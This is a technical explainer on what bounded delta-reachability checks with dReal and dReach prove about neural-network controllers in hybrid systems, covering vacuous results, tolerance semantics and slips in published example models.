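# What bounded delta-reachability proves about the safety of learned controllers

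## What is being checked when a learned controller is called safe?

Bounded delta-reachability checks mathematical models of machines that combine continuous motion with discrete switching. The user supplies a model and a set of forbidden states, and a program searches for a path from a permitted starting state to a forbidden one. The path can include only a fixed maximum number of switches and last a limited amount of time, and the program allows a small numerical tolerance, delta, in its comparisons. *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) describes the technique and a tool for it, dReach, which runs on top of the dReal solver. The test cases included models of atrial fibrillation, a prostate cancer treatment and a quadcopter, but none contained a neural network.

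A learned controller is a control law, usually a neural network, whose parameters are set by training and then stay fixed. Such controllers often do well in trials, but trials cover only the situations someone chose to test. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that good empirical performance is not enough for driving, robotics and power systems, and they report a growing demand for proofs about the controller and the machine together. Researchers in the area usually use the term "neural network control systems", as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) do in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, which covers a friendly competition between verification tools.

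### The closed loop

Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, worked with a car that drives at constant speed V and has to follow a straight line. Two numbers describe its state: d, the distance from the line, and θ, the angle between the car's heading and the line. The geometry gives the motion, with a prime standing for rate of change and u for the steering command:

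d' = V sin θ, θ' = −u

Engineers call the system being controlled the plant, which here is described by these two equations. In general, a plant has the form x' = f(x, u), where x lists the state variables and u is the control input. The controller is a function u = h(x). For the car, h is a neural network that takes d and θ as inputs, has one hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 neurons, and outputs the steering command. Tuncali and colleagues used an evolutionary search to adjust the network's weights to reduce a simulated car's tracking error on a practice path, then froze the weights.

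Substituting the controller into the plant equation gives x' = f(x, h(x)), which has no free input. This equation models the closed loop, in which the controller and the machine it steers each take the other's output as input. From any starting state, the equation determines what the car does next.

That equation treats the network as if it ran continuously, but digital controllers sample the state at intervals. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) models a controller that runs once every Δ time units and holds its chosen action constant until the next run (a "zero-order hold"). Because a car could cross a boundary and come back between samples, the paper tracks every state the machine may pass through during that time. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) instead treats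 the plant as a function from one sampled state to the next and ignores the states in between. This is simpler but gives a weaker notion of safety for a physical machine.

### Hybrid automata, and two kinds of invariant

*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) describes the behaviour of a hybrid automaton as a sequence of flows, during which the mode stays the same and the variables evolve continuously, and discrete jumps, at which the mode can change and some variables may take new values.

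The documentation of dReal has a small example, a ball that bounces with air drag. Its variables are the height x and the velocity v, and it has two modes:

- In the falling mode the flow is x' = v and v' = −9.8 + 0.1v². The ball may stay in this mode only while v ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0. When x = 0 it can jump to the rising mode, and the jump resets the velocity to −0.95v.
- In the rising mode the drag term changes sign, so v' = −9.8 − 0.1v². The ball may stay in this mode only while v ≥ 0 and x ≥ 0. When v = 0 it can jump back to falling, with no reset.

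The initial states complete the model: falling mode, height at least 5, velocity zero.

A mode invariant is a condition that must hold for the automaton to stay in a mode. Gao and colleagues explain that jump conditions specify when the automaton may switch modes, while mode invariants specify when it must. The ball has to bounce at x = 0 because the falling mode does not allow a negative height.

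The sampled car fits the same format with two added variables, a clock c that runs at rate 1 and a variable u that holds the current command. There is one mode, with mode invariant c ≤ Δ. When c = Δ, a jump resets c to 0 and sets u to h(x). Each run of the network uses one jump, which matters when a check limits the number of jumps.

The word "invariant" has two meanings in this literature, and confusing them can make a controller look proved safe when it isn't. A mode invariant is a part of the model that the modeller writes down, and nothing about safety follows from it. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every initial state and that no trajectory leaves. Someone has to find such a set and prove that it has these properties. If it also contains no unsafe state, it proves that the model is safe forever. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*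 (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) writes these three conditions as a formula that a solver can check.

Writing a safety requirement as a mode invariant could make an unsafe controller appear safe. Suppose a modeller adds |d| ≤ 5 to the car model as a mode invariant, meaning to record that the car should stay within five units of the line. The model's trajectories now stop at that boundary, so none goes further out, whatever the network does. The invariant does not prevent the real car from leaving the road. In dReach's input format, the keyword `invt` introduces mode invariants, so dReach assumes the conditions listed under it rather than proving them.

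### Safety as a claim about every trajectory

A trajectory is one possible history of the model. It begins in an initial state, follows the flow of its current mode while the mode invariant holds, and jumps where a jump condition allows it. The unsafe set contains the states that the designer forbids. A set is reachable if at least one trajectory enters it.

For the car, Tuncali and colleagues defined the initial states as those within one unit of the line and within π/16 (about 11 degrees) of the correct heading. They defined the unsafe states as those more than five units from the line, or with a heading error of nearly a right angle or more. Safety then means that no trajectory starting from an initial state ever reaches an unsafe one.

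The claim that a learned controller is safe covers every initial state, of which there are infinitely many, and every later time. A thousand one-minute simulations cover only a thousand of those states and one minute from each. The full claim, called unbounded safety here, is that no trajectory of the model reaches the unsafe set at any time, after any number of jumps. Bounded safety also covers every initial state, but it covers each trajectory only up to a limit. In dReach, the limit is a (k, M)-bound, which allows at most k jumps and at most M units of time in each mode.

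Kresse and colleagues make this distinction in their definition of a certified controller. A controller can be "certified safe to horizon H", where H is a finite number of control steps. It is certified for H = ∞ only if there have been no unsafe states so far and the computed set of states at some step lies entirely inside the previous step's set.

The analysis has to account for time because a state can be harmless in itself and still make failure unavoidable. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car approaching an obstacle too fast to stop. It has not hit anything yet, but every action it can still take ends in a collision. A check that looks only one step ahead finds the fault just before the failure, though the mistake may have been made many steps earlier.

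### The network alone and the network in the loop

Much of the work on verifying neural networks concerns a different kind of statement, namely that for every input in a given box, the output lies in another given box. For the car, one might prove that whenever d is between 1 and 5 and the heading is roughly right, the steering command turns the car back towards the line. This property describes a single evaluation of h and does not involve the speed V. At a higher speed, the same network might therefore overshoot the line and run off the other side.

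Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vancomycert* that network verifiers consider the network in isolation and leave out both the dynamics and time. In their case study, a network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which damages the kidneys at high concentrations. They check, roughly, that if the current concentration in the blood is at or below the limit, then that concentration plus the peak contribution of the proposed dose is too. An automatic verifier can handle this condition because it is linear in the network's output. But the condition alone doesn't prove that the patient stays below the limit dose after dose. That guarantee is about the closed loop, and it depends on both the network property and a separate proof about the drug model, which Sirman and colleagues wrote in the proof assistant Rocq.

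The difference lies more in the formula being checked than in the software. Li and colleagues apply a network verifier to the map from one state to the next, which combines the plant and controller, so each application bounds only one step of the closed loop.

### Why no algorithm settles the exact question

No program can take any hybrid automaton and any unsafe set and always answer correctly whether the set is reachable. In other words, exact reachability is undecidable, even for very simple models. Henzinger and colleagues proved this for timed automata with one added stopwatch. The variables of a timed automaton are all clocks running at rate 1, and a stopwatch is a clock that the automaton can pause.

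Their proof makes the automaton simulate a two-counter machine, a minimal computer with a short program and two whole-number counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever halts. Henzinger and colleagues store a counter in the reading of a clock, typically by making the reading proportional to (1/2)ⁿ when the counter is n. Adding one to the counter halves the reading, and subtracting one doubles it. Arbitrarily large counter values fit into a short interval because real numbers can be arbitrarily close together. The automaton reaches a certain mode exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm for reachability would also decide halting.

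Schilling and Zimmermann showed that reachability is undecidable for learned controllers even when the plant only copies the network's output into the next state. Their network has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and it uses the common ReLU activation, max(y, 0). The three values represent a two-counter machine's position in its program and its two counters, and each pass through the network carries out one instruction. Even with a single starting state, deciding whether the loop ever reaches the target is again the halting problem. The undecidability comes from the loop. For one pass through a ReLU network, with input and output sets described by linear constraints, the corresponding question is NP-complete, so it is decidable but potentially very slow to answer.

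These theorems rule out a method that works on every model, but they do not rule out proving that a particular controller is safe. A time limit alone does not remove the difficulty, since Gao and colleagues point out that even bounded reachability is undecidable for simple classes of hybrid automata. They address this by relaxing the question slightly.

### dReal, dReach and the tolerance

dReal is a solver for formulas over the real numbers. Given a formula with unknowns, it looks for values that make the formula true. It accepts polynomials, trigonometric and exponential functions and solutions of well-behaved differential equations, so it can take in networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh as well as the plant's motion. Li and colleagues count it among the general-purpose solvers that people have used on neural controllers, and they add that such methods typically scale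 poorly.

dReach is the front end. It reads a hybrid automaton, an unsafe set (the "goal" in its input file) and a number of jumps, and it writes out the statement "some trajectory with this many jumps ends in the unsafe set" as one formula. For the bouncing ball with ten jumps, the formula has a starting and a final height and velocity for each of eleven flows, plus eleven durations of at most 3 time units. The first flow must start in an initial state, each later flow must start where a jump put it, the mode invariants must hold throughout, and the last flow must end in the goal. A solution to the formula is therefore a candidate for a bad trajectory, and the hoped-for result is that there is no solution.

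The solver uses a method that Gao and colleagues (2012) call "branch-and-prune". It starts with a box containing all permitted values of the unknowns and removes parts where the formula cannot hold. For example, suppose x − y² = 0, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. The solver can remove the upper half of y's range, from 2 to 4, because y² would be at least 4 there and x is at most 2. When it can remove nothing more, it splits the box and repeats the process on each piece. The search ends when every piece has been removed or when it reaches a tiny box that may or may not contain an exact solution.

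Delta-weakening gives that surviving box a precise meaning. For a chosen small number δ > 0, the delta-weakening of a formula loosens every inequality in it by δ: t > 0 becomes t > −δ, and t ≥ 0 becomes t ≥ −δ. An equation t = 0 becomes |t| ≤ δ. Whatever satisfies the original formula also satisfies the weakened one, but the converse can fail. The solver returns one of two answers:

- "unsat": the original formula has no solution.
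- "delta-sat": the delta-weakened formula has a solution.

An equation can have no solution while its weakened version has one. For example, no real x solves x² + 0.0005 = 0, but with δ = 0.001, x = 0 satisfies the weakened version. The solver may then report either that the original equation has no solution or that the weakened version has one. Allowing either answer makes the problem decidable. Gao, Avigad and Clarke proved that for every positive δ, an algorithm exists that always stops with a correct answer, provided that each unknown ranges over a bounded interval.

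dReach translates the answers back into statements about the model. If the formulas for every number of jumps from 0 to k are unsat, the model has bounded safety within the (k, M)-bound. If one of them is delta-sat, the verdict is delta-unsafe: the delta-weakened model reaches the delta-weakened unsafe set within the bound.

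## What exactly does a bounded "safe" answer cover?

When dReach finds no path to an unsafe state, it has ruled out only a particular set of trajectories, which may be smaller than the user supposes. The (k, M)-bound limits a trajectory to k jumps and M units of time in each mode. The definition in Gao and colleagues also restricts the continuous variables to a bounded region X.

### The formula, quantifier by quantifier

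A trajectory with k jumps has k + 1 flows. Write xᵢ for the state at the start of flow i, yᵢ for the state at its end and tᵢ for its duration. Apart from some bookkeeping that assigns a mode to each flow, the formula Reach(k, M) is:

∃ x₀, y₀, …, xₖ, yₖ in X and ∃ t₀, …, tₖ in [0, M] such that

- init(x₀)
- flow(xᵢ, yᵢ, tᵢ), for each i from 0 to k
- ∀ s in [0, tᵢ] ∀ z in X: if flow(xᵢ, z, s) then inv(z), for each i from 0 to k
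- jump(yᵢ, xᵢ₊₁), for each i from 0 to k − 1
- unsafe(yₖ)

The "there exist" line requires each flow to have a start state and an end state in X and a duration of at most M. The "for all" line requires the state z at every moment s of a flow to satisfy the mode invariant. The other lines join the flows into one trajectory from an initial state to an unsafe one, as in the ten-jump formula for the bouncing ball.

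The formula checks for an unsafe state only at yₖ, the state at the end of the last flow. This covers the whole of that flow, because tₖ can take any value up to M, so the flow can end at any moment when the state is unsafe. It doesn't cover the earlier flows. If a car leaves the road during flow 2 and is back on it by flow 5, its trajectory may give no solution to Reach(5, M), but the part up to the moment it leaves the road solves Reach(2, M). A "safe" answer therefore needs the formula to be false at every depth from 0 to k, where depth means the number of jumps.

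*Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2013) reports results for a bouncing ball with drag. The formula was delta-sat at depths 10 and 20 and unsat at depth 40, so a user who ran only depth 40 would have missed the earlier arrivals.

*SMT Encoding of Hybrid Systems in dReal* (Bae, Kong and Gao, 2015) describes the normal procedure, which starts at depth 0 and solves the formula at each successive depth. dReach's options can override this. For example, the command on dReal's website contains `-k 10 -l 10`, which sets both the highest and the lowest depth to 10, so dReach solves only the formula for depth 10. That suits a search for a ten-jump trajectory, but an unsat answer would not cover depths 0 to 9.

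### How much time the bound covers

M limits each flow separately, so the total time is at most (k + 1)M. It is often far less because mode invariants and jump conditions end most flows early.

For the sampled car, each run of the network uses a jump, so no flow lasts longer than Δ. If Δ is 0.1 seconds and k is 3, dReach's default, there are four flows and the check covers 0.4 seconds of driving. With M set to 3 seconds, (k + 1)M would be 12 seconds, but the check would still cover only 0.4 seconds, and raising M further wouldn't change that. Covering one minute would require k = 599.

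The water-tank controller in Bae and colleagues has the same structure. It reads the water level once per period and makes a jump each time, even when the pump stays on. Their check of two connected tanks at k = 3 therefore covers at most four control periods.

M limits the time spent in each mode, but it is easy to mistake for a limit on total time. dReal's website introduces its time bound as "an upper bound on the time duration", and only the description of the input file makes clear that the variable `time` measures time in each mode. STLmc, another bounded checker, lists separate settings for the number of steps, total time and the duration of a mode in its *Command Line Options*.

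### The limits built into the answer

A "safe" answer from dReach holds only within these limits:

- The initial set. If the file contains only starts within one unit of the line, the answer does not apply to a car that starts two units away.
- The declared range of each variable. Together these ranges make up the region X.
- The number k of jumps.
- The time M for each flow.
- The unsafe set. The answer concerns only the dangers that the user wrote down. If the file forbids leaving the road but has no condition on heading, the car may spin on the spot and still count as safe.
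- Strictly imposed mode invariants, an assumption about models in which the same state can have several futures.

A car steered by a fixed network has one possible flow from each state, but if the model also contains an unknown wind, there are many. The "for all" line in the formula then requires every possible flow from xᵢ to satisfy the mode invariant, although a bad trajectory needs only one flow that satisfies it.

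For example, a drone might be in a mode whose invariant is "height at least zero". From the same starting state, a downward gust would push it below zero and an upward gust would push it into a power line. Because the downward flow breaks the invariant, the formula excludes that starting state, and with it the collision with the power line. The solver can then return unsat even though the model contains a collision.

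Gao and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. They call mode invariants strictly imposed if, whenever two flows from the same state are possible, at each moment either both satisfy the invariant or neither does. In an earlier version of the framework, *Delta-Complete Reachability Analysis (Part I)* (2013), Gao, Kong and Clarke tried to handle the general case by adding another layer of "there exists". By 2014 the group had concluded that the formula would have to quantify over whole trajectories, and conjectured that no formula of the ordinary kind can fully express this.

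For a closed loop with no disturbance, the assumption holds automatically because there is only one flow. Users who model wind, sensor noise or uncertain friction as a free choice within a flow have to check the assumption themselves.

### How an answer can be true and empty

The declared ranges cause more trouble in practice than the other limits because they look like harmless technical details. The encoding that Bae and colleagues describe turns each declared range into conditions on the variable's value at the start and end of every flow. The theoretical restriction is tighter, since a trajectory has to stay inside X throughout.

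The formula's variables can't take values outside their declared ranges, so the search excludes any trajectory that leaves those ranges, along with everything it would have done later. If no trajectories remain, the formula is false. The answer "safe" is then correct for the model with its declared ranges but gives the user no information about the machine.

For the car, a declared range can exclude every unsafe state, just as the mode invariant |d| ≤ 5 can. Suppose the only unsafe condition in the file is being more than five units from the line. If the modeller declares a range of −5 to 5 for d, X contains no unsafe states, so every formula is unsat.

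A subtler version involves the steering command. The variable u, which holds the network's latest output, also needs a range. If the modeller declares −1 to 1 and the network outputs 1.7 in some state, the jump cannot assign that value to u, so the trajectory ends just when the output is unexpected. A badly trained network could therefore look safer than a good one.

Verification researchers call such a result vacuous. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes the same problem in testing, where a simulated run can satisfy a requirement for an unintended reason. For instance, a run in which the brake never comes on satisfies any requirement about what happens after braking.

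### The bouncing ball printed in 2015

An example shows how easily a variable's range can leave a model with no possible trajectories. *dReach* (Kong, Gao and colleagues, 2015) introduces the tool's input format with a bouncing ball that has the same two modes and initial states as the one described earlier. The height x ranges from 0 to 15, the velocity v from −18 to 18, and the time in each mode from 0 to 3. The drag coefficient D is 0.45, gravity g is 9.8, and the ball keeps 0.9 of its speed at each bounce. The goal is to reach the falling mode at a height of at least 0.45. The tool's defaults are k = 3 and a tolerance of 0.001.

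The printed equation for the falling mode is

v' = −g − Dv²

As printed, the drag term −Dv² speeds up the falling ball. Velocity is negative during the fall and gravity makes it more negative, so the drag term should be positive to oppose gravity, but −Dv² is negative.

The consequences follow from a short calculation, which is not in the paper but uses only its numbers. Let w be the ball's downward speed and s the distance it has fallen. Then w' = g + Dw² and s' = w, and dividing the first equation by the second gives d(w²)/ds = 2(g + Dw²). For a ball that starts at rest, the solution is

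w² = (g/D)(exp(2Ds) − 1)

Here g/D is about 21.8. If the file's units are metres and seconds, the ball reaches 18 metres per second after falling ln(1 + 324/21.8)/0.9, or about 3.07 metres. A ball dropped from 5 metres would hit the ground at about 44 metres per second, and one dropped from 15 metres would hit it at nearly 4,000.

The only jump out of the falling mode requires x = 0. Every permitted start is at least 5 metres up, so every ball passes the speed limit of 18 well before it lands. No end state for the first flow satisfies both the jump condition and the declared range, so no trajectory in this model makes even one jump. The time limit doesn't prevent the jump, since a ball dropped from 5 metres would land after about 0.7 seconds. Loosening the conditions by the tolerance of 0.001 cannot close the gap between 18 and 44, so a correct solver has to return unsat at every depth from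 1 upwards.

A user would probably not notice the fault with the printed goal, because the ball starts in the falling mode above 0.45 metres and so meets the goal at depth 0, before it moves. The fault would show up with a question about the rebound, such as whether the ball can rise above 14 metres after a bounce. dReach would correctly find that it can't, at every depth from 0 to 3, but would also find that the ball can't be in the rising mode at all.

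In the listing on dReal's website, the source of the earlier example, drag opposes the motion in both modes. In that version a falling ball never exceeds 9.9 metres per second, comfortably inside the range. Slides for a talk on the tool, Kong's *dReach* (2015), repeat the signs of the paper. This looks like a slip in a listing that someone later corrected, and not like a deliberate model. For a drop from 5 metres, the listings give these values:

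| Listing | Speed at the ground (m/s) | Can the ball bounce? | Height of first rebound (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, as printed | 44.0 | No, the range ends at 18 | – |
| The same, with both drag signs reversed | 4.6 | Yes | 0.65 |
| Website of dReal | 7.9 | Yes | 2.3 |

The middle row also shows why checking a single depth is not enough. With the signs reversed, the ball meets the printed goal at depth 0 and again at depth 2, when it falls back from 0.65 metres. At depths 1 and 3 it is in the rising mode, so it can't meet the goal. From depth 4 on, it doesn't get high enough, because the second rebound reaches only 0.34 metres.

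The website is also inconsistent. The text below the listing still gives the old constants, 0.45 and 0.9, and the formula file that supposedly comes from the listing makes drag proportional to v, while the listing uses v². The solver therefore analysed a different model from the one in the listing. In the solver's model the ball does bounce, and dReal found a starting height of about 8.73 metres from which it gets back above 0.45 metres after five bounces.

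Gao and colleagues made a similar mistake in a 2014 worked example. Their ball starts at height 10, and its falling mode has the invariant v ≥ 0 and the equation x' = v. The height can never decrease in that mode, so the ball never reaches the floor and the model cannot make a single jump. This doesn't affect their theorems, and their benchmark ball evidently did bounce, since the solver found trajectories with 10 and 20 jumps. But the experts who built the tool still published this error in an example with only two variables, and there are many more places to make such an error in a model of a car with a neural network inside it.

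### Testing for emptiness

Some verification tools check for vacuous results automatically. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) describes MELA, a method that checks requirements of the form "whenever α happens, β holds". When a requirement passes, MELA also checks whether α can ever happen, and reports the pass as vacuous if it can't. The dReach options that Kong and colleagues list include no such check, so users have to build it themselves.

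The simplest test is to replace the unsafe set with an ordinary state that the machine ought to reach, and to run each depth separately by giving `-k` and `-l` the same number. The tutorial *δ-Complete Decision Procedure and dReal* (Zufferey, 2016) has a file that would serve as a pattern. A ball without drag starts at 10 metres, its velocity can range from −100 to 100, and the goal is to pass a height of 1 metre on the way up. By conservation of energy, the ball hits the floor at 14 metres per second and passes the goal height at about 13.3, so the solver should find a trajectory at depth 1. An unsat answer would prove that something in the file is wrong. A delta-sat answer is reassuring but slightly weaker evidence, because it concerns the delta-weakened model.

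This test also needs to be run at more than one depth. Suppose someone repairs the 2015 file by widening the velocity range to −50 to 50 but doesn't change the equations. A ball dropped from 5 metres can now land at 44 and leave the floor at about 40, so the test succeeds at depth 1. But the printed equation for the rising mode is v' = −g + Dv², which makes the ball accelerate upwards at that speed. It never slows to v = 0, as the next jump requires, so the test fails at depth 2 and exposes the second error.

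Reaching an ordinary state shows that some trajectories stay within the declared ranges, but others may have left them and been excluded. A stricter test is to widen every declared range a little and make the old limits the goal. For the ball, this means a velocity range of −20 to 20 and the goal v ≤ −18 or v ≥ 18. Velocity changes continuously during a flow, so the ball can't leave the old range without passing through speeds between 18 and 20. If the formula is unsat at every depth from 0 to k, no flow up to depth k left the old range. The printed file would fail this test at depth 0, after a fall of about three metres.

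Jumps need a separate check because a reset can move a variable past the strip without landing in it. For the sampled car, the reset is u = h(x), so the user has to show that the network's output stays within the range declared for u whenever d and θ are within theirs. A network verifier can check this.

To find out how much time a check covers, a user can add a clock that runs at rate 1 in every mode and that no jump resets. Checking whether the clock can reach ten seconds at each depth up to k shows whether any trajectory in the search lasts that long. The clock also needs a declared range, which should extend to at least (k + 1)M because a smaller range would remove the longer trajectories from the search.

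## What does the tolerance delta change in each answer?

The tolerance delta affects only dReach's "delta-unsafe" answer. That answer applies to the model loosened by delta, so it may indicate a real danger or be a false alarm. A "safe" answer applies to the model exactly as the user wrote it, within the limits of the check.

### The decidability theorem

Gao and colleagues proved that an algorithm can always stop and correctly give one of these two answers, for every positive rational δ, every k and every M. Their theorem covers hybrid automata with variables that stay in a bounded region, continuous flows, strictly imposed mode invariants, and functions that a computer can approximate to any desired precision. If the exact model is safe within the (k, M)-bound but the weakened one is not, both answers are correct and the algorithm may return either.

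The proof uses a lemma that the weakened formula Reach(i, M) is true exactly when the weakened model has a trajectory with i jumps that ends in the weakened unsafe set. When δ = 0, the lemma applies to the original formula and model. The algorithm runs a solver like dReal on the formula for each i from 0 to k. If the solver finds every formula false, the lemma with δ = 0 implies bounded safety for the original model. If the solver finds that one of the formulas is true after weakening, the lemma with the chosen δ implies only that the weakened model has a trajectory ending in the weakened unsafe set.

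Such a solver can exist because a bounded region needs only finitely many sample points. Gao and colleagues (2012) rewrite the formula as equations of the form f = 0. Each f changes by less than δ/4 between points that are close enough together, so they lay a grid that fine over the region and compute every f at every grid point, with an error below δ/8. There are two possible outcomes:

- At some grid point, every computed value is smaller than δ/2 in size. The true values there are smaller than 5δ/8, so the weakened formula has a solution.
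- At every grid point, some computed value is at least δ/2 in size. The true value of that f is at least 3δ/8 at the grid point and at least δ/8 at every point nearby. The original formula therefore has no solution anywhere in the region.

The argument fails when δ = 0 because an approximate computation can't distinguish zero from a very small value. Formulas that contain "for all" need a more general version of the theorem, which the same group proved separately.

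The grid shows that an algorithm exists, but it is too slow to use. The ten-jump formula for the bouncing ball has 55 unknowns, so a grid with 1,000 points per unknown would have 10¹⁶⁵ points. Branch-and-prune avoids most of this work by discarding whole boxes at once, although its worst case is still exponential.

The lemma has a gap when δ is positive and the model has mode invariants. The formula imposes an invariant through the line "if flow(xᵢ, z, s) then inv(z)", which is equivalent to "the distance from z to the flow is greater than 0, or inv(z) holds". Weakening changes "greater than 0" to "greater than −δ", which is true of every z. Taken literally, the weakened formula therefore drops the invariant, and a falling ball could pass through the floor. The published proof works through the unweakened case and presents the weakened one as an easy extension. The encoding that Kong and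 colleagues describe for the tool avoids the problem by applying the invariant directly to the flow at each moment, so weakening only loosens it by δ. The gap does not affect "safe" answers, since they use the lemma only with δ = 0.

### A worked example

Suppose a point starts at x = 0 and moves with x' = 1 for at most 3 time units, with no jumps. The unsafe set is x ≥ c, and δ is 0.001. The formula asks for a start x₀, an end y₀ and a duration t₀ between 0 and 3 such that

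x₀ = 0, y₀ = x₀ + t₀, y₀ ≥ c

In the exact model, y₀ can be at most 3. Weakening the formula lets x₀ be as large as δ, lets y₀ exceed x₀ + t₀ by δ, and lowers the threshold to c − δ. The limit on t₀ stays the same because the definition does not change the ranges of the unknowns. The weakened formula therefore has a solution whenever c is at most 3 + 3δ, which is 3.003 for δ = 0.001.

| c | Does the exact model reach the unsafe set? | Does the weakened model? | Permitted answer |
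|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes, at time 3 | Yes | delta-unsafe |
| 3.0005 | No | Yes | either |
| 3.01 | No | No | safe |

A false alarm can occur in the row for 3.0005. A user who gets one can lower δ and run the check again. With δ = 0.000125, the weakened model reaches only thresholds up to 3.000375, so the solver must return "safe".

The asymmetry also applies to other uses of the solver, such as checking an inductive invariant or a barrier certificate. The solver searches for a violation, and only an unsat answer is a proof.

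### "Safe" does not prove a safety margin

An answer of "safe" with δ = 0.001 does not guarantee safety when everything is off by 0.001. For example, when c = 3.0005, the solver may answer "safe" even though the weakened model reaches the unsafe set. Branch-and-prune would give that answer because x₀ is 0 and t₀ is at most 3, so y₀ is at most 3 and cannot meet the requirement y₀ ≥ 3.0005.

A "safe" answer means the same thing whether the user sets δ to 0.1 or to a billionth, though a smaller δ prevents some false alarms.

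The misreading may have entered the research literature. *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (Moggi, Farjudian and colleagues, 2017) credits earlier work with proving "safety of a hybrid system subject to some noise bounded by δ". One of the two papers it cites appears to be by Gao, Kong and Clarke. A delta-complete solver does not prove safety under noise, because it can report that a system is safe whenever the exact model is safe, even if the weakened model is not. For the same reason, Gao and colleagues slightly overstate the benefit when they write that delta-decisions strengthen verification by exposing robustness problems, since the solver can expose such a problem but is not guaranteed to.

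A user who wants a margin has to put it into the model before the check, for example by enlarging the unsafe set. If the point must stay at least 0.1 short of c, the file should declare x ≥ c − 0.1 unsafe. A "safe" answer then proves the full 0.1 margin.

Another way is to enlarge the dynamics. If the speed may be wrong by up to 0.01, the modeller can write x' = 1 + w, where w is a new variable with w' = 0 and an initial value between −0.01 and 0.01. The point can now reach 3.03, and a "safe" answer covers every constant speed error in that range. For the sampled car, each jump could also give w a new value to model a gust that changes from one control period to the next. Each state still has only one possible flow, so the mode invariants remain strictly imposed.

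### How the slack accumulates

The three deltas in the example come from the initial condition, the flow and the unsafe set. Every further jump adds more. Suppose the point makes k identity jumps, which leave x unchanged. The weakened model allows an error of δ in each of the k jumps and each of the k + 1 flows, plus δ at the start and δ at the threshold. The total is

k + (k + 1) + 2 = 2k + 3

times δ. With δ = 0.001, ten jumps give a slack of 0.023. One minute of the sampled car needs 599 jumps, and for this simple point that many would give about 1.2, which is more than the one-unit offset from which the car may start.

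Unstable dynamics magnify the slack. Take x' = x with x(0) = 0 and M = 3. The exact state stays at 0 forever, but any error grows by a factor of e³, about 20, during each full flow. With δ = 0.001 and identity jumps, the weakened model reaches the following thresholds:

| Jumps | Largest c that the weakened model reaches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 8.95 |

If the unsafe set were x ≥ 5, the solver could report this motionless model as delta-unsafe after two jumps.

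### Is a delta-unsafe system really unsafe?

Gao and colleagues argue that users should treat a system as unsafe if it fails under a perturbation within a reasonable δ, because real machines always face small disturbances. The unstable example supports their argument. Under x' = x, a state of exactly 0 stays there only if nothing disturbs it, so engineers should not rely on it staying there.

The trouble is that delta loosens the formulas and not the physics. Gao and colleagues themselves point out that the perturbation is purely syntactic, meaning that it acts on the written description of the system. Two descriptions of the same machine can therefore have different weakenings:

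- Units matter. With height in metres, a δ of 0.001 lets the ball bounce a millimetre above the floor. With height in kilometres, it lets the ball bounce a metre above the floor.
- So does the number of modes. Splitting one flow into two with an identity jump changes nothing about the motion, but it raises the slack in the first example from 3δ to 5δ.
- For a learned controller, the encoding of the network matters too. If the formula contains u = h(x) as a single equation, the weakened command may be off by 0.001. If it has a separate equation for each neuron, each one gets its own tolerance. With 1,000 hidden neurons and output weights of size 0.1, the command could be off by 0.101.

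The weakened model also omits disturbances that real machines face. It allows an error of δ at the end of a flow, however long the flow lasts, whereas a steady wind has more effect the longer it blows. In the first example, a speed error of 0.01 carries the point to 3.03, past the threshold of 3.01, yet even the weakened model is safe for that threshold.

In *Relating Syntactic and Semantic Perturbations of Hybrid Automata*, Roohi, Prabhakar and Viswanathan (2018) studied how far loosening the formulas can change the behaviour. One of their examples has two clocks, x and y, that start at 0 and always agree. The only jump to a certain mode requires x < 2 and y > 2, so the automaton never reaches that mode. For any positive δ, the weakened conditions x < 2 + δ and y > 2 − δ both hold when the clocks read 2, so the mode becomes reachable. The solver may still answer "safe" for this example,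 but no choice of δ forces it to.

In another example, an automaton alternates between two modes. Loosened jump conditions let it stay in one of them slightly longer on each visit. With δ = 0.001, the extra time adds up to a full time unit after about a thousand visits, which allows a jump to a mode that the exact automaton can never enter. Any positive δ has the same effect after enough jumps.

The main theorem applies when all the inequalities are non-strict (≥ rather than >), the functions are continuous and the variables have bounded ranges. Under these conditions, for any number of jumps k and any distance ε, there is a δ small enough that every trajectory of the weakened model with at most k jumps stays within ε of a trajectory of the exact model. So if the exact model is safe for k jumps, dReach returns "safe" when δ is small enough. A user can find such a δ by starting at 1 and halving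 it repeatedly.

The theorem can't be used to calculate ε for a chosen δ, such as 0.001, because its proof is by contradiction and gives no formula. Roohi and colleagues leave open whether one can compute a suitable δ from a given ε. The theorem also covers only a bounded number of jumps, so arguments by induction need a stronger notion of robustness.

Someone who has to decide without further analysis can sensibly treat "delta-unsafe" as "unsafe" by default. But this describes the machine poorly, because the reported trajectory may depend on errors that only the encoding introduced. Running the check again with a smaller δ, and simulating the exact model from the reported starting state, will often show whether it does. If the answer changes to "safe", the margin is still unknown and needs its own check with an enlarged model.

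### What "exact" depends on in practice

The theorem describes an ideal algorithm, not the program a user runs. Gao and colleagues (2012) proved that branch-and-prune is delta-complete if and only if its pruning step never enlarges a box, never discards a real solution, and leaves only boxes that pass an interval test for a possible solution. A "safe" answer depends above all on the second condition. If the program discards a box that contains a collision, it can report "safe" for a model that crashes.

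The program has to round each lower bound down and each upper bound up to keep every real solution, both when it evaluates functions and when it encloses the solutions of differential equations. The tool that Gao and colleagues presented in 2014 relied on outside packages for logical search, interval pruning and differential equations, so an error in any of them could make the tool wrongly answer "safe".

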